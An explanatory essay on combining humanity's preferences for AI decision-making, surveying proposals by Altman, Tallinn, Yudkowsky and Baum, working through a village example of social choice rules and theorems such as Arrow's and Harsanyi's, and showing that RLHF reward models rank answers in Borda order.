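# Combining the World's Preferences with AI: Different Aggregation Rules for Different Kinds of Decision

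## What it means to combine the preferences of everyone in the world

Preference aggregation means combining what many people want into one collective decision. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study it under the name "social choice". Elections use ballots to do this and markets use purchases, but ballots and purchases reveal very little about what each person wants. A ballot records only a few marks, and what people buy depends as much on their wealth as on how much they want it. AI systems that can hold a conversation could learn far more, and several people who build or fund AI have proposed using such systems, or more powerful successors, to find out what humanity as a whole wants and act on it.

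*Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024) reports the plainest version of this idea. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a thought experiment in which an AI spends a couple of hours asking you about your values, does the same with everybody else, and then concludes that it can't make everybody happy all the time. Interviewing roughly eight billion people for two hours each would take 16 billion hours, so the interviews would need a machine. Altman's quoted description ends with the AI's conclusion that it can't please everybody. Confino adds, in paraphrase, that the AI could go on to reach a consensus about what the public's well-being requires, but neither of them explains how it would do so from billions of conflicting interviews.

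Altman had made a similar remark a year earlier. Perrigo, in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, quotes him as saying in November 2023 that "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences." Here too he described how AI could collect people's preferences but not how it would combine them.

### The terms, in a shared house

Suppose three people share a house and have saved enough for one purchase: a sofa, an oven or a washing machine. A preference is one person's judgement that some option is better than another. The full list of what each person in the group prefers is a preference profile, and theirs looks like this:

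| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | sofa | oven | washing machine |
| Omar | oven | washing machine | sofa |
| Ruth | washing machine | sofa | oven |

Someone has to elicit these preferences, which means finding them out through a vote, a questionnaire, a long conversation, or by noticing who complains about what. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the profile into one collective ranking, choice or division. "Buy whatever most people put first" is an aggregation rule, though here it produces a three-way tie. "Let Ruth decide" is also an aggregation rule, and it always gives an answer, but Ines and Omar would have good reason to object to it.

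The table holds ordinal preferences, which only rank the options. Cardinal preferences also include how much better one option is than another. If Ruth has a newborn and washes everything by hand, while Ines would just like somewhere softer to sit, the housemates may feel that Ruth would gain more from a washing machine than Ines would from a sofa. That is an interpersonal comparison, which people make every day without an agreed unit of measurement.

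The housemates would probably settle different decisions in different ways. They might vote on the purchase, require everyone's agreement before a fourth tenant moves in, and leave the colour of each bedroom to whoever sleeps in it. Purchases, new tenants and bedroom colours are each a domain, meaning a class of decisions that people treat alike.

### Tallinn's mechanism and Yudkowsky's extrapolation

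Similar ideas predate Altman's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published the text of a 2017 talk by Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and later funded AI safety research. Whenever Tallinn spoke publicly about aligning AI with human values, someone asked whose values he meant. He used to answer that most human values are too obvious to notice, such as everyone's preference for a planet at roughly room temperature. In 2017 he conceded that this left a "massive" problem of aggregation. He thought asking people would not solve it, because their stated values differ from their actual ones and because values change over time.

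Tallinn proposed that researchers design mechanisms to "transparently and robustly aggregate global opinion" on the kind of future worth aiming for. The mechanisms had to be hard to game or corrupt, and open so that people could trust them to serve everyone. He thought they would probably also need a veil of ignorance, which in philosophy means judging an arrangement without knowing your own place in it. In Tallinn's version, a person could benefit from the system only as a random member of humanity. AI developers could then show the public that they were working towards a future other people had endorsed, and the mechanism might eventually guide a superhuman AI. He also saw a risk of collusion, because anything that helps people coordinate also helps them collude.

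These are all requirements for a mechanism, but Tallinn did not say which aggregation rule it should use. In a conversation at Effective Altruism Global (2018), a conference for people who try to use evidence and argument to do good, he called his thinking about technologies for global coordination "very diluted".

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had earlier gone into more detail and trusted people's answers less. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to work out the volition of all humanity, on moral questions as well as factual ones. It would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together.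 It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restated the aim as discovering what goals we would want on reflection, rather than programming in a particular ethical theory. Under this approach, the AI elicits people's preferences by predicting what they would say after a great deal of thought, and may never ask them.

Yudkowsky sketched a way of combining the results based on what he called coherence. Coherence rises as more people actively agree with a wish, and as they hold it more strongly or base it on a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though confused opposition counts for less than clear opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The whole approach depends on comparing the strength of different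 people's preferences, and Yudkowsky gives no method for doing so.

He would have the AI require less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen. It would need less consensus to rule out a narrow range of futures than a wide one, but more consensus to steer into a narrow range than a wide one. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" In his example, there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now.

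The asymmetry protects people from an AI that has misjudged their deeper wishes, but it also protects whatever is already in place. Yudkowsky saw this drawback before he had finished the essay. If every large change needs wide agreement, humanity may never escape a poor starting design, because "compromise is itself a meta-rule" and people would have to compromise on how to get rid of it. He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence. They might suit a good society later, but he would put them in the AI's starting procedure only if they did not obstruct better rules. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry, Yudkowsky considered the whole proposal obsolete almost immediately. The essay supports a narrower reading. He did call the proposal obsolete and acknowledged that he might scrap the idea within a year, but in the text he revised the status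 of those rules and kept the plan of asking humanity what system it wants.

### Baum's three decisions

Yudkowsky accepted that the AI might look for humanity's coherent wish and find none, in which case it should stop and not force an answer. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, raised a different difficulty. Society has no single aggregate view waiting for an AI to find, he argued, because it has many, and which one the AI finds depends on how its designers told it to look. They have to make three decisions:

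- Standing: who or what belongs to the group whose views the AI takes into account.
- Measurement: how to identify each individual's views. This is elicitation under another name.
- Aggregation: how to combine the individual views into one, including how much each of them counts.

Baum illustrates these with a self-driving car that can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or more efficiently, which suits almost everyone else. Researchers he cites found that a car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming, which adds up to a lot of energy across a global fleet. A car that learns its habits from its occupants gives standing only to them, excluding everyone else, including the people who will live with the pollution later.

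Even one passenger's preferences can be hard to measure. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that learns her preferences from her driving will speed, while one that uses a questionnaire will save energy. Engineers could easily build either, and each has some claim to reflect her true view. Evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond people whose actions contradict their stated values. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates range from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Some of that spread arises because the studies asked about different goods, such as money and health, but much of it appears to come from the choice of method.

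In discussing aggregation, Baum uses a set of preferences with the same pattern as those in the shared house. When the housemates vote on two options at a time, a majority prefers the sofa to the oven, the oven to the washing machine, and the washing machine to the sofa. The Marquis de Condorcet documented this kind of cycle in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 showed that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Measuring how strongly each person feels can break the cycle, but this takes more work, and some people hold values they refuse to trade off at all. One person may think heavy pollution is categorically wrong, while another thinks the same of any restriction on driving. An AI that accepted both views as stated would record two infinitely strong, opposing preferences.

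Baum notes that aggregation stops mattering when people's measured preferences agree. If all three housemates wanted the oven most, nearly any sensible rule would lead them to buy it. The lack of an aggregate view is therefore a problem mainly for contested questions, though those are the questions for which anyone would want to aggregate preferences.

Baum also denies that designers can "let the AI figure it out", since their three decisions determine how it would do so. He compares this with women's suffrage in the United States and other countries, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky had already granted much of this ("The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision"). He hoped, though, that a merely adequate starting procedure would be enough to find a better one, by asking people which procedure they would prefer. That depends on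 whether different reasonable starting points lead to the same result. Yudkowsky said that they might converge or settle into different end states, and that he could accept several good ones. For Baum, the dependence on the starting point is the whole problem, because it means the designers have made the ethical choices they hoped to leave to society.

### One rule or several, and who decides

Baum treats aggregation as producing one societal view to guide everything an AI does. The housemates, by contrast, vote on some things and leave others to each person, which raises the question of whether an AI's aggregation rule should also depend on the kind of decision. Yudkowsky's lower bar for vetoes is a small step toward varying the rule. Nobody seems to have published a worldwide scheme that assigns a rule to every kind of decision, so the idea has to be assembled from voting theory, political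 philosophy and research on AI.

Somebody would also have to choose the rule, or set of rules, a right that can be called aggregation-rule authority. At present AI companies exercise it over their own products. Roytburg (2025), in *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*, reports Altman's claim that he wants ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view", which would require someone to choose the weights. Altman also said that philosophers and ethicists inform the model spec, OpenAI's code of behaviour for its models, but that he and the board ultimately decide it. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said. OpenAI has paid for experiments in public input, but this arrangement leaves the authority with the company's leadership, even though the views in the average are supposed to be everyone's.

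Both questions are easier to handle once we know what the combined preferences will govern. People who propose aggregating the world's preferences have had at least four different things in mind, and they sometimes shift between them.

Altman's weighted average concerns a model's behaviour, including when ChatGPT refuses a question, how it frames an answer and when it pushes back. These choices affect hundreds of millions of people, but a company can revise them quickly and need not make them the same for everybody. Altman could imagine, for example, ChatGPT telling terminally ill adults that assisted suicide is among their options in countries where it is legal.

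His 2023 remark began as a comment on the rules for OpenAI's systems, but he spoke of "mass-scale direct democracy", and Perrigo immediately saw that the phrase covered much more than those rules. Direct democracy makes public policy. People who dislike one chatbot's rules can switch to another chatbot, but a tax or a criminal law binds even the people who voted against it.

Dividing resources is different again, because a group can often split a resource, unlike a law. Tallinn gives an extreme example in his talk. Decision theorists at an Oxford workshop had discussed how humanity might keep just one galaxy out of 100 billion if AI alignment failed, and he calculated that even one galaxy would provide 50 star systems for every person alive. With that much to share, an equal split is an obvious candidate for the rule.

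Yudkowsky's proposal, and ultimately Tallinn's, concerned humanity's long-run course. A mistake there could bind people who are not yet born, and present preferences may be a poor guide. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues against aiming at any specific utopia because we don't know enough about what the best future would be. Yudkowsky similarly said that where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide.

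## The main aggregation rules and how they disagree

Aggregation can be hard even without a tie like the one among the three housemates. The standard rules can disagree just as badly in a group with a clear majority.

Suppose 100 villagers own a field and have to choose one of three plans for it: A, B or C. Each villager gives each plan a value for how good it would be for them, where 0 means they would get nothing out of it. Their answers fall into three groups:

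| Villagers | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 6 | 5 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 35 | 0 | 9 | 4 | B, C, A |
| 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 | C, B, A |

For now, we assume that everyone answers honestly and that a 5 from one villager means the same as a 5 from another, though neither assumption is safe. We write vᵢ(x) for the value that person i gives to plan x.

### Rules that use only rankings

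Pairwise majority voting compares the plans two at a time. Plan x beats plan y if more people prefer x to y than y to x. B beats C by 86 to 14, but A beats both by 51 to 49, so the village chooses A. The rule gives everyone an equal say and needs only ordinal preferences, so nobody has to explain how much they care. But ignoring how much people care is a problem here, because if the village switched from A to B, each of the 51 would lose one point and each of the 35 would gain nine.

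Plurality voting counts only first choices. It also picks A, but the two rules can pick different winners when no option has more than half of the first choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes an electorate in which 34% rank one candidate first and the other 66% rank that candidate last. The 66% split their first choices equally between two rivals, so the candidate they like least wins.

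The Borda rule ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the other options:

Borda(x) = the sum, over every other option y, of the number of people who prefer x to y

B scores 135 because 49 people prefer it to A and 86 prefer it to C. A scores 51 + 51 = 102, and C scores 49 + 14 = 63. Dividing by the number of voters gives averages of 1.35, 1.02 and 0.63 without changing the order. Giving two points for each first choice and one for each second choice produces the same totals. B wins because nobody ranks it last. The rule favours broadly acceptable options, and it still needs only rankings, though each person's ranking must be complete. It matters beyond elections because some methods of training language models approximate it.

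Rules that use only rankings can disagree even more than this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, which I relabel X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. Z wins under Borda with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates Z, which has the fewest first choices, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. Pairwise majority voting produces a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A method called ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, X's over Y, so Y wins.

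### Rules that use how much people care

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's values and picks the option with the largest total:

Sum(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + vₙ(x)

- A: 51 × 6 = 306
- B: (51 × 5) + (35 × 9) + (14 × 1) = 584
- C: (51 × 3) + (35 × 4) + (14 × 5) = 363

B wins easily. The rule prioritizes total benefit, regardless of who receives it. It requires cardinal preferences and gains that can be compared in size between people.

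The Nash product, which the mathematician John Nash derived for bargaining problems, multiplies people's gains instead of adding them:

Nash(x) = (v₁(x) − d₁) × (v₂(x) − d₂) × … × (vₙ(x) − dₙ)

Here dᵢ is what person i gets if the group fails to agree. If that is zero for everyone, A scores zero, because 49 people would gain nothing from it and a single zero makes the whole product zero. B scores 5⁵¹ × 9³⁵ × 1¹⁴, or about 10⁶⁹, and C scores 3⁵¹ × 4³⁵ × 5¹⁴, or about 10⁵⁵. The rule favors agreements that leave everyone with something. It also doesn't require comparing the size of different people's gains. If one villager doubled all of her values, every plan's product would double and the order would stay the same. But using the rule does require knowing what each person gets without an agreement. If failing to agree meant that the village got C, the 14 would each lose four points under B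 and would refuse it. No plan would then make everyone better off, so C would stay.

The maximin rule looks only at whoever each option leaves worst off:

Maximin(x) = the smallest of v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x)

The smallest values are 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so C wins under maximin. The rule protects people from being sacrificed to a larger group. It requires information about who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. The philosopher John Rawls defended a related principle for goods such as income and liberties, and favoured a refinement called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The number of people in each group doesn't affect the maximin result. If only one villager disliked B as much as the 14 do, and the other 13 joined the 35, C would still win.

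Prioritarian rules fall between the sum and maximin. They add up a transformed version of each value so that gains to badly off people count for more. With square roots, the totals are about 125 for A, 233 for B and 190 for C. B still wins, but C is much closer to it than under the plain sum.

### Thresholds, lotteries and shares

A threshold rule keeps the status quo unless enough people prefer something else. Under a two-thirds rule, a plan replaces the status quo if at least two-thirds of the group prefer it. Suppose the village already uses its field as C proposes. B passes because 86 people prefer it to C. A fails because only 51 prefer it to C, and it also fails to replace B once B is in place. Under a unanimity rule, everyone must prefer the change, so C stays because the 14 object to both A and B.

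Both versions need only rankings and an agreed status quo. They promote stability and protect people from changes that others want to impose on them. However, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the village had started with A, a two-thirds rule would have kept A, and unanimity would preserve whichever plan came first. Yudkowsky's worry that humanity could be unable to escape a poor starting design applies to rules of this kind.

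Under the random-voter rule, the village draws one ballot and does whatever that person ranked first:

Probability of x = the number of people who rank x first ÷ n

That gives A a 51% chance, B 35% and C 14%. The rule needs only first choices, and it gives every person the same chance to decide. No minority is permanently shut out, but the expected total value is about 411, well below the 584 from choosing B, and there is a 14% chance that the village ends up with C, which 86 people like less than B.

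Lotteries seem less strange for chatbots than for villages, because chatbots already choose their words partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers could aggregate people's preferences into a probability for each possible answer. They suggest that fairness might be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question.

If the village can split the field, it doesn't need a lottery. Under proportional division, each plan gets a share of the land equal to its share of first choices: 51%, 35% and 14%. If people's benefits rise in proportion to area, the 51 get 5.23 points each, the 35 get 3.71 and the 14 get 1.05. These are the same averages they would expect from the lottery, without the risk of losing everything. The total is still only 411, because first choices don't show that B is a good compromise. Division looks better when the first acre is worth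 more than the tenth, but it's useless for anything that can't be split, such as a law.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | beats B and C | beats C | loses to both | A | rankings |
| Borda | 102 | 135 | 63 | B | full rankings |
| Sum of values | 306 | 584 | 363 | B | cardinal values, comparable gains |
| Nash product | 0 | about 10⁶⁹ | about 10⁵⁵ | B | cardinal values, a no-agreement point |
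| Maximin | 0 | 1 | 3 | C | comparable levels |
| Two-thirds to leave C | 51 in favour | 86 in favour | status quo | B | rankings, a status quo |
| Unanimity to leave C | 51 in favour | 86 in favour | status quo | C | rankings, a status quo |
| Random voter | 51% | 35% | 14% | a lottery | first choices |
| Proportional division | 51% | 35% | 14% | a split | first choices, a divisible good |

### May's theorem and the case for majorities

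With only two options, majority voting has a claim that no other rule can match. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of votes. ("Domain" here means the set of preference profiles a rule can handle, rather than a class of decisions.)
- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
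- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some people move towards an option and nobody else changes, the result doesn't move away from it, and a tie breaks in its favour.

Any other rule for a two-way choice has to give up at least one of these. A two-thirds threshold with a default gives up neutrality because it favours the default. That can be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury, where the presumption of innocence deliberately favours one verdict.

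May's theorem does not show that the majority's choice is the better one. Its conditions concern how a rule handles votes, and votes don't record how much each voter has at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved that, in a choice between two options, weighting each person's vote by how much they stand to gain or lose maximises total benefit. Between A and B, the 51 have one point each at stake, which gives A 51 weighted votes. The 35 have nine points each and the 14 have one each, which gives B 329. This weighting violates anonymity, and a village might reasonably refuse to use it, if only because somebody would have to decide whose stakes were high.

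The original theorem also covers only two options. The village could use it to justify choosing A over B, but would need a further argument to justify deciding among three options through a series of two-way votes.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule for turning the rankings of a fixed, finite group of two or more people into one collective ranking can satisfy five conditions at once. The rule should accept every possible combination of individual rankings (universal domain) and always return a complete ranking, with ties allowed but no cycles (ordering). If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking should put x above y (weak Pareto). How it ranks x against y should depend only on how individuals rank x against y, not on how they rank other options (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Finally, no one person's strict preferences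 should always prevail (non-dictatorship).

The shared house shows the central step. A group is decisive if the collective ranking always follows its members when they agree. Suppose Ines and Ruth are decisive together. Both prefer the sofa to the oven, so the house must rank the sofa above the oven. If the house also ranks the sofa above the washing machine, Ines gets her way on that pair against the other two. If it doesn't, the washing machine is at least level with the sofa and therefore above the oven, so Ruth gets her way on that pair against the other two. Either way, one person prevails alone, and independence means she must prevail whenever people's preferences on that pair are the same. The rest of the proof extends her power to every other pair. In a larger population, weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive, and repeating this step shrinks the decisive group until it contains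 one person, a dictator.

Every familiar rule breaks at least one of these conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except ordering, because it can produce cycles. Borda breaks independence. If the 51 villagers ranked C above B instead, nobody's view of A against B would change, but A would have 102 points and B only 84, so their order would flip.

Critics disagree about how much this matters. The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others blame the theorem's conditions, especially independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the lack of arguments for that condition as surprising. It also presents Gerry Mackie's objection that "irrelevant" alternatives are often relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, voters' opinions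 of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot, could be evidence of how they compared Al Gore with George W. Bush.

The village example supports Mackie. If the village had never considered C, Borda would choose A by 51 to 49, and adding C makes B the winner. The result changes because of where people rank C. The 35 place it between B and A, which suggests that they see a wide gap between those two, and their gap is in fact nine points. The 51 place nothing between A and B, and their gap is one point. Borda uses C as a crude measure of how strongly people feel, though a different set of options could make that measure misleading.

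Arrow's theorem also doesn't establish how often rules fail, only that every rule fails for some preference profile, which a given group may never have. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting can't cycle if the number of voters is odd and they all have single-peaked preferences. This means that the options can be arranged along a line so that each person likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from that person's favourite. Preferences about tax rates often fit this pattern. Experiments with deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue, are consistent with the idea that discussion moves preferences towards it.

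The villagers' preferences are also single-peaked, with the plans in the order A, B, C. An even number of voters can produce ties, but there are none here, so majority voting gives a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C. The rules disagree even though the village has none of the cycles that made Condorcet and Arrow famous, because they measure different things.

### What cardinal preferences buy, and what they cost

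Arrow's rules use only people's rankings. He thought it made "no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, so he saw no use for information about the strength of preferences, even if someone could measure it. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using cardinal preferences doesn't remove Arrow's impossibility if we can't compare one person's scale with another's. The impossibility disappears once we can compare people in at least one respect. We can use maximin if we can compare their levels of welfare, or the sum if we can compare their gains and losses. A meaningful zero for each person can also be enough, which is why the Nash product doesn't need a common unit.

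The sum is the simplest aggregation rule. Arrow's framework excluded it by using only rankings, but it satisfies all of his conditions when they are restated for values. It always produces an ordering, because totals are numbers. It satisfies independence, because the gap between two options' totals depends only on the values people give to those two options.

The first drawback is that somebody has to justify the comparisons between people. In the village, these can be quite wrong without changing which plan the sum picks. A would win only if each point from the 51 were worth more than about 6.5 points from everyone else. Maximin is more sensitive to such errors. Suppose the 14 are stoical and underrate their own lives, so that all their values should be three points higher. The sum still picks B by the same margin, because every plan gains the same 42 points. But the lowest value under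 B is now 4, against 3 under C, so maximin switches to B.

One fix is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for their least favourite plan and 1 for their favourite. The totals are then 51 for A, 71.8 for B and about 29.6 for C. This rescaling makes a very strong interpersonal comparison, because it treats the distance between best and worst as equal for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone satisfied with cheap food and someone satisfied only with caviar. It's hard to see why fairness would require treating both as equally well off when each gets what they want.

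Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki seek richer answers from voters without measuring welfare. They want voters to grade options, as teachers grade essays, with the highest median grade winning. If we treat the villagers' values as grades, the medians are 6 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so A wins. Whether extra information favours the compromise therefore depends on how the rule uses it. Late in life, Arrow accepted that grades open up possibilities his framework had left out. But grades work only if a "good" from one voter means roughly what it means from another, so the problem of comparing people's answers largely remains.

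In approval voting, people tick every option they find acceptable, so the winner can change with their idea of what counts as acceptable, even if their values stay the same. If the villagers approve of anything worth at least 6, A wins with 51 ticks. If they approve of anything worth at least 5, B wins with 86. If they approve of anything worth at least 3, all 100 approve of C.

Researchers still disagree about whether interpersonal comparisons are strictly necessary. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the claim that they are necessary is false on a narrow reading, but defends a broader version of it. In practice, any rule for combining preferences worldwide that takes into account how strongly people feel must rest on some assumption about what their answers have in common.

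### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The economist John Harsanyi offered a different argument for adding up utilities, which begins with choices under risk. The 51 value A at 6, B at 5 and C at 3. If those numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent a person's preferences between gambles, each of the 51 would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C (⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 3 = 5).

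The theorem, which Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, introduced, has three assumptions. Every individual ranks gambles by expected utility. So does society, or the planner judging on its behalf. And whenever every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

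u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Under the indifference condition, society's judgement can depend only on individual utilities. Because society and the individuals all average over a gamble's possible outcomes in the same way, society's utility has to be a linear function of theirs. Mongin (1994) calls this result one of the most fascinating in early social choice theory.

Harsanyi's theorem rules out maximin and the Nash product as ways for society to rank gambles, for anyone who accepts all three assumptions. It doesn't fix the weights, which could even be negative under the indifference condition alone. Stronger versions of the Pareto condition make them positive, but not necessarily equal. In the village, the theorem therefore allows any of the three plans, depending on the weights. B wins with equal weights. A wins if each of the 51 counts more than about 6.5 times as much as anyone else,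 and C wins if each of the 14 counts more than about five times as much.

There is also a dispute about what the utilities measure. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes what the philosopher John Broome called "the standard objection", that the theorem supports utilitarianism only if the utility numbers have something to do with well-being. Someone who hates taking risks will accept B in place of a very good gamble and so assign B a high number, but that doesn't prove she would enjoy B more than a bolder neighbour would. Sen pressed objections of this kind. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assuming that it can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted version of the utilitarian sum for evaluating outcomes. This ties utility more closely to well-being,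 although sceptics can still reject the assumption about gambles.

### When people misreport what they want

These calculations assumed honest answers, but the rules give people reasons to lie. Under Borda, the 51 can help A by pretending that B is their last choice. If between 34 and 38 of them do this, A wins. If 40 or more do, the winner is C, the plan they like least. The 14 can respond by pretending to prefer B to C, since B is worth one point to them and A nothing. If 36 of the 51 have lied, this response makes B win again.

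The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that many other rules share Borda's vulnerability to false rankings. It covers any rule that accepts every possible combination of rankings, always chooses exactly one winner, and has at least three options that can win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, there is some combination of rankings for which someone gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard published a proof in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite published one in 1975.

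Dropping any one of the theorem's conditions allows a rule that voters can't manipulate. When there are only two options, voters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences under majority voting. The same is true when preferences are single-peaked, provided that people can submit only rankings of that kind. The random-voter rule avoids the theorem because the preferences don't determine a single winner. Your ballot matters only if the village draws it, and then your first choice wins, so you have no reason to lie.

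The theorem doesn't predict how many people will lie. To lie effectively, people need to know how others will vote, and for some rules, working out the best lie is computationally very hard. An AI that could predict everyone's answers might make both easier, though that is my inference, not a result from voting theory. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, warns that people who label data for AI companies may answer strategically if they think certain patterns will benefit them.

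Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that strategic voting is beneficial if we judge elections by total utility and take a realistic view of how voters behave. The village example partly supports him, since whether strategic voting helps depends on which voters are better at it. When the 51 bury B, they reduce total utility from 584 to 306, but when the 14 compromise on B, they restore it.

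Asking for cardinal values makes exaggeration even easier. Suppose the villagers score each option from 0 to 10. If the 51 who prefer A give it 10 and everything else 0, A gets 510 and B falls to 329. If everyone does the same for their favourite, the totals are 510, 350 and 140. These are the first-choice votes multiplied by ten, so the result is the same as in a plurality vote and the scores no longer show how strongly people feel.

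### Why the preferences can't choose the rule

Even if the villagers could not lie and their welfare were fully comparable, there would still be a choice between rules. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, given further conditions including equal treatment of persons and a minimal concern for equality, the only rules left are leximin and those that follow the utilitarian sum except perhaps when totals tie. Leximin picks C and the sum picks B. Both rules already take all of the villagers' values into account, so those values can't settle which rule is right.

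If the villagers vote on the rule instead, and they know their own preferences and care only about the field, each will rank the rules by the plans they produce. A majority vote will then choose a rule that leads to A, and a Borda count over three rules, one leading to each plan, will choose the one that leads to B. The villagers' preferences determine a plan only once someone has chosen how to count them, and in this village that choice could have produced any of the three plans.

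## The aggregation rule already inside trained language models

Companies that train chatbots have already chosen a way to combine people's preferences, whether or not they thought of it as a choice. They typically use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model using many people's judgements of its answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work on how RLHF settles disagreements between those people. In its simplest form, RLHF applies something close to the Borda rule.

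### From comparisons to a chatbot's answers

RLHF starts with a base model that can already answer questions, and then goes through three steps:

1. Collecting comparisons. For a prompt x, such as a user's question, the model writes two answers and an annotator picks the better one. The developer repeats this with many prompts and many annotators.
2. Fitting a reward model. This is a scoring function, r(x, y), that gives a number to any answer y. The developer adjusts it until its scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
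3. Adjusting the policy. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer. The developer changes it so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step needs a way to turn scores into predictions. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

Probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of one point predicts that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of three points predicts 95%. If y⁺ is the answer an annotator chose and y⁻ the one she rejected, the developer looks for the scores that make this total as small as possible:

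Loss = the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the chosen answer scores three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores three points lower. The formula suits a group of people who share one underlying view and sometimes make mistakes. If half the annotators prefer one answer on principle and half prefer the other, the labels look the same as if everyone had found the two answers equally good.

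In the third step, the developer penalises the model for drifting too far from the base model. The new policy maximises the average score minus 1/β times the drift, where drift is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the ideal case this gives:

New probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β × r(x, y))

A larger β makes the model follow the scores more aggressively.

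### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

The central theorem concerns a single prompt and an ideal fit. Suppose the developer knows exactly what share of the population prefers each answer to each other answer, and can give every answer any score, independently of the rest. An answer's Borda score is then the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues prove that the scores with the smallest Bradley–Terry loss, provided they are finite, put the answers in Borda order:

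r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′)

At the best fit, slightly changing any one answer's reward can't reduce the loss. This implies that each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so of any two answers, the one with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward. The equation behind this proof appeared in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

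Suppose the 100 villagers are the annotators, and A, B and C are three answers a chatbot could give when someone asks what to do with the field. If the developer samples the three pairs equally often, A wins 51% of its comparisons with B and 51% with C, for an average of 51%. B wins 49% against A and 86% against C, for an average of 67.5%. C averages 31.5%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, then A, then C.

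Solving for the scores gives about 0.50 for B, 0.03 for A and −0.52 for C. These scores predict that 61% of villagers prefer B to A, when only 49% do. The reward model gets this wrong because it has to score all three answers on a single scale. B beats C easily and A barely beats C, so B's score has to be well above A's, even though slightly more people prefer A.

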